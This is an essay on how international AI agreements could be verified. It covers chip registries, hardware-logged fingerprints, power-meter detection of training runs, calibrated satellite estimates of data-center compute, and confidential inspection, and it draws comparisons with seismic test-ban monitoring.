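Under most proposals for verifying AI agreements, the data would go to governments or inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job into confirming that an operator used its declared computers as it says and confirming that it has no large undeclared ones.

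A chip registry would help with the second task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer and storage site, while inspectors and cameras watch the factories. The industry is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Fist says that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips and that TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of those. But Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking on the same podcast, thinks a lot of untracked compute probably already exists.

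Other proposals rely on records that hardware makes automatically. A device on the chip or the network cables logs what the computers do and calculates a fingerprint from each log. The fingerprint is a short string that doesn't reveal the log's contents, and an altered log would produce a different one. The operator hands over the fingerprints at once and keeps the logs. Later it takes the logs to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. A computer there recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that the logs are unchanged, checks the logs against the agreed rules and releases only the result.

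*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes such a system. They think that nobody could verify rules about data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Fist adds that operators could publish the fingerprints. Outsiders would then know that a log existed on a certain date, but not what it contained or whether it was true.

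To check whether a log is true, inspectors can rerun parts of the computation on computers they trust. Suppose that an operator lies about a fraction f of the segments of a training run, and inspectors rerun n segments chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the segments are false, rerunning 300 segments gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. But the inspectors need temporary access to the model and its training data, so the public could not repeat the test on a commercial model.

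Inspectors would use power meters and network taps to check whether the operator had declared everything. They would estimate a site's total computing and subtract the declared computations. If the estimate were off by 10 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide 10,000 of them. Baker and colleagues warn that keeping errors small might require a device for every chip, and so millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

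Some proposals depend on on-site inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous verification at declared sites and would require operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Under *Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an executive council would receive reports from checks on banned research and keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The Institute for Progress describes AI inspectors that would read an operator's secret files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase their own memory.

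Governments could also share tests of the models themselves. Harack and colleagues want each state to keep part of its tests secret, because developers could otherwise prepare their models for the questions. They also call for open projects to build tests and verification tools that anyone could use.

The table shows who would receive the data under each proposal. The last column is partly guesswork, because the proposals are mostly about protecting the data.

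| Proposal | Main recipient | What the public might get |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Governments in the agreement | National totals |
| Records kept by hardware | A neutral data center | Fingerprints and final results |
| Network and power measurements | Inspectors | Recordings from research computers |
| Inspections | A treaty organization | Summaries of findings |
| Shared evaluations | Governments and developers | Open tests and scores of released models |

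In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, several policy writers from the Institute for Progress ask companies to publish information about how far AI has automated their research, so that outside experts can model the trends and publish their own conclusions. This would help, but the companies would still choose and produce the figures.

### How AI monitoring compares with the WWSSN

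Seismic waves carried information about the explosion itself, but satellite images of a data center mostly show the building. Its electricity use would reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle roughly once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center and found that a meter outside the operator's control could usually detect this rhythm, and that hiding it was expensive. Other work with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm, and the method still needs testing at a real facility.

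Someone would also need permission to install the meter. The WWSSN's stations in Iran and Pakistan recorded Soviet explosions without Soviet consent, but only satellites could monitor AI in a similar way. Governments could at least agree not to obstruct them. Uppsala University (2026) found ten clauses in past treaties that forbid interference with another country's satellites and other monitoring systems, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A similar clause for AI could stop operators from hiding their cooling equipment under a false roof, which would help private analysts as well as governments.

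AI monitoring has no standard instrument comparable to the WWSSN's seismograph. AI chips in millions of machines already measure their own power and temperature, but the operator's software reads the values and could replace them with old or invented ones. An independent meter would be more trustworthy. It could adapt the WWSSN's calibration pulse by switching a known electrical load on and off every day, so that anyone with a copy of the recording could check its scale.

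Cheap copying is the easiest condition to meet, since digital files cost almost nothing to share. But an open archive would have to pay for the right to republish high-resolution satellite images.

Most users of the WWSSN studied earthquakes. Research on electricity could similarly attract people to data-center records. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) combines satellite images with energy statistics to study the strain AI puts on regional power systems. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from researchers who built it to study grid stability, and they adapted their detection method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

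Seismologists who studied earthquakes learned most of what they needed to identify explosions. Engineers who study the power use of data centers learn to judge claims about compute, but they learn very little about what an AI model can do. A community that formed around power-use records would therefore be qualified to check only some of the important claims about AI.

Measurements of known AI workloads are scarce, though more are becoming public. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and took recordings while the chip trained and ran 17 open-weight models and while it did 25 other kinds of work. From these recordings, a computer could nearly always distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. They released all 1,610 recordings, including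 680 in which they had tried to disguise training. Seismologists were in a similar position after the Rainier nuclear test, with good records of one explosion but little idea how far those records applied elsewhere.

Larger experiments could supply the missing cases. The Institute for Progress proposes a competition in which teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. If the organizers published the recordings, outsiders would have examples in which they knew who had cheated, much as Vela Uniform's Sterling test gave them a known example of a muffled explosion.

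The field also lacks people and money. The Institute for Progress says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic count. Tom Milton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers work on it full time, and that the world has spent less than £15 million on the technical research. Milton runs Amodo and would profit from more spending, but workshop attendance also suggests that the field is tiny. About 40 people attended what Naci Cankaya calls the first workshop of its kind in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

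AI monitoring is a small field, but so was American seismology before Vela Uniform, so it could still grow quickly. Equipment may be a greater obstacle. A student could study the WWSSN's films with little more than a magnifier and a ruler, while a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. Students could learn to analyze satellite images and published recordings for much less, but making new recordings would require access to shared machines.

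### A public record of data-center power and compute

A practical first scheme would rely on evidence already visible from outside. A group of universities could publish quarterly estimates of the power and compute of each AI data center above, say, 100 megawatts. Each entry would include an error range, the images and permits behind the estimate, and all earlier versions, so readers could see when and why a figure had changed. Epoch's database already does part of this. The most useful addition would be reference sites whose actual power and compute are published.

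The operators of these sites would release their metered electricity use, chip counts and cooling equipment specifications. Public research computers such as Isambard in Britain and Alps in Switzerland are the obvious candidates. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers have used it to train an open model, Apertus, so those researchers could also report what the machine was doing at any given time. But Alps has only about a tenth as many chips as Huawei is running at Horinger, so a few companies would have to volunteer larger sites.

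Analysts would publish their estimates for each reference site before the operator released the true figures, so that they could not adjust their method to fit. Suppose they overestimated the power of five sites by 30, 10, 25, 40 and 20 percent. Their typical ratio of estimated to true power would be

(1.30 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.40 × 1.20)^(1/5) ≈ 1.25.

They would then divide their other estimates by 1.25, so 300 MW would become 240 MW. The same correction would bring all five reference estimates within about 12 percent of the true values, which gives a rough idea of the remaining random error.

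This correction could fail at a site with different equipment, so the scheme would need at least one reference site in China, with Chinese chips and cooling units. A Chinese university might be more willing than a company to provide one.

Reference sites could also provide something like an announced test explosion. The operator would run the chips at a low level during one satellite pass and at full power during a later one. Analysts could compare the images to learn how water vapor, moving fans and infrared heat change with the load. This would help them tell a working building from an idle one.

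A calibrated estimate of compute also sets a limit on how much training a site could have done:

operations = H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ per second × share of peak speed × seconds.

The figure of 10¹⁵ is roughly the peak speed of one H100, in operations per second, at a numerical precision common in training. At Epoch's central estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, 100 days of training at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. At Epoch's highest estimate of 141,000 and full peak speed, it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷. Outsiders could therefore confidently reject a claim that a model was trained there in 100 days with 10²⁸ operations, although they could not use these figures to show that anyone had trained a model there.

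| Claim | Could the scheme test it? |
|---|---|
| A company has 500 MW of computing equipment running at a named site | Yes, within the error range |
| One named site has ten times the compute of another | Usually, if analysts know the types of chip |
| A country has no undeclared large data center | Only by finding one and disproving the claim |
| A site only runs finished models | No |
| A developer used less than a stated amount of compute for a model | Only if the limit exceeded everything its known sites could do, and it had no others |
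| An unreleased model is safe, or has doubled the speed of research | No |

Public estimates would thus work best for checking claims about the size of physical things. They could still be useful in political arguments, because governments and companies often make such claims when they warn that a rival is catching up or announce that a new site is open.

### Objections and replies

Developers can copy a model or improve its training method without changing anything a satellite can detect. They might also divide the work among many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the smaller scale, hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can also draw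 power continuously, so electricity use would not identify an AI site.

The scheme would miss most of these places, but it could cover the largest projects. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing resources used to train the most advanced models doubled roughly every six months for a decade. As long as the leading developers keep building very large sites, outsiders will have something to measure.

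Publication could also reveal secrets. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, uses the history of test-ban verification to warn that monitoring data may show an adversary how fast a country can mobilize its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Researchers have already used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to reconstruct the designs of AI models. Future AI systems may extract even more from stored data, which is a serious problem for an open archive because nobody can take back data that others have copied.

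Less detailed data would be safer. A meter must take more than two readings a second to capture a cycle that repeats once a second, so a quarterly average would hide the rhythm of training, but it also couldn't be used to tell training from inference. A reasonable compromise would be to publish detailed recordings only from research computers running open models, and averages from commercial sites. Major governments already have good satellites, so they would learn little from a public estimate of a building's size.

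Another danger is that the monitored company will control the instrument. It could forge readings from its chips or install extra cooling units to make a site look larger. Analysts can compare satellite estimates with permits, grid connections and chip sales, and a company would struggle to falsify all of them consistently. Voluntary readings are less reliable. The LessWrong post acknowledges that they would mostly come from operators nobody was worried about, and that a company might take part to appear open without accepting real verification. Such readings would help in developing methods but would be poor evidence that a company was complying with an agreement.

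Compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Seismologists could use the same magnitude-yield equation for years because the rock under Semipalatinsk did not change, but better training methods keep increasing the capability developers get from the same amount of compute. Models can also solve harder problems without more training if they compute for longer before answering. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign that will eventually stop being useful. This objection is largely correct, and calibration cannot remove it. Independent tests of released models would only partly solve the problem.

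The community might also form too slowly. The Berkner panel reported in 1959, Sykes published his test of Wilson's theory in 1967, and the main public work on Soviet yields came in the 1980s. Daley notes that the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed much of the CTBT's monitoring system, worked for two decades. A student who begins a doctorate on AI monitoring in 2027 might finish after governments have made their most important decisions about AI.

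AI monitoring could grow faster by recruiting people who already know satellite imagery, signal processing or power engineering. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install some external verification devices within several months if governments made a focused effort. Baker and colleagues expect capable AI agents to help with the technical work. This gives reason to hope for useful tools within a few years, but a group of experts with enough standing to contradict a government may take longer to develop.

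### The case for confidential inspection

Confidential inspectors could find out things that no public record of buildings can show, including which program the chips ran, what data went into a model and how an unreleased model performed. A well-designed tool could let them do this without exposing much else. Fist cites an X-ray scanner that American inspectors used at a Soviet missile factory under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It measured the diameter of each missile leaving by rail, which showed whether the treaty banned it, without revealing the rest of the design.

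Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been. That preparation would include developing secure ways to inspect hardware without revealing private information. Milton notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets, and suggests similar trials at British data centers.

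For an agreement that limited training, confidential inspection would be more important than open data, because inspectors could see the relevant evidence. But outsiders would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions, and governments could still argue about how much doubt was acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments that seismic data could not have determined.

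Inspectors could make their work easier to check by publishing their methods and the results of trials on computers whose activity was already known. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing is trying something similar on a small scale, running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Outsiders could learn from such trials how often a method misses cheating or raises a false alarm, even if they never saw the evidence from a company's data center.
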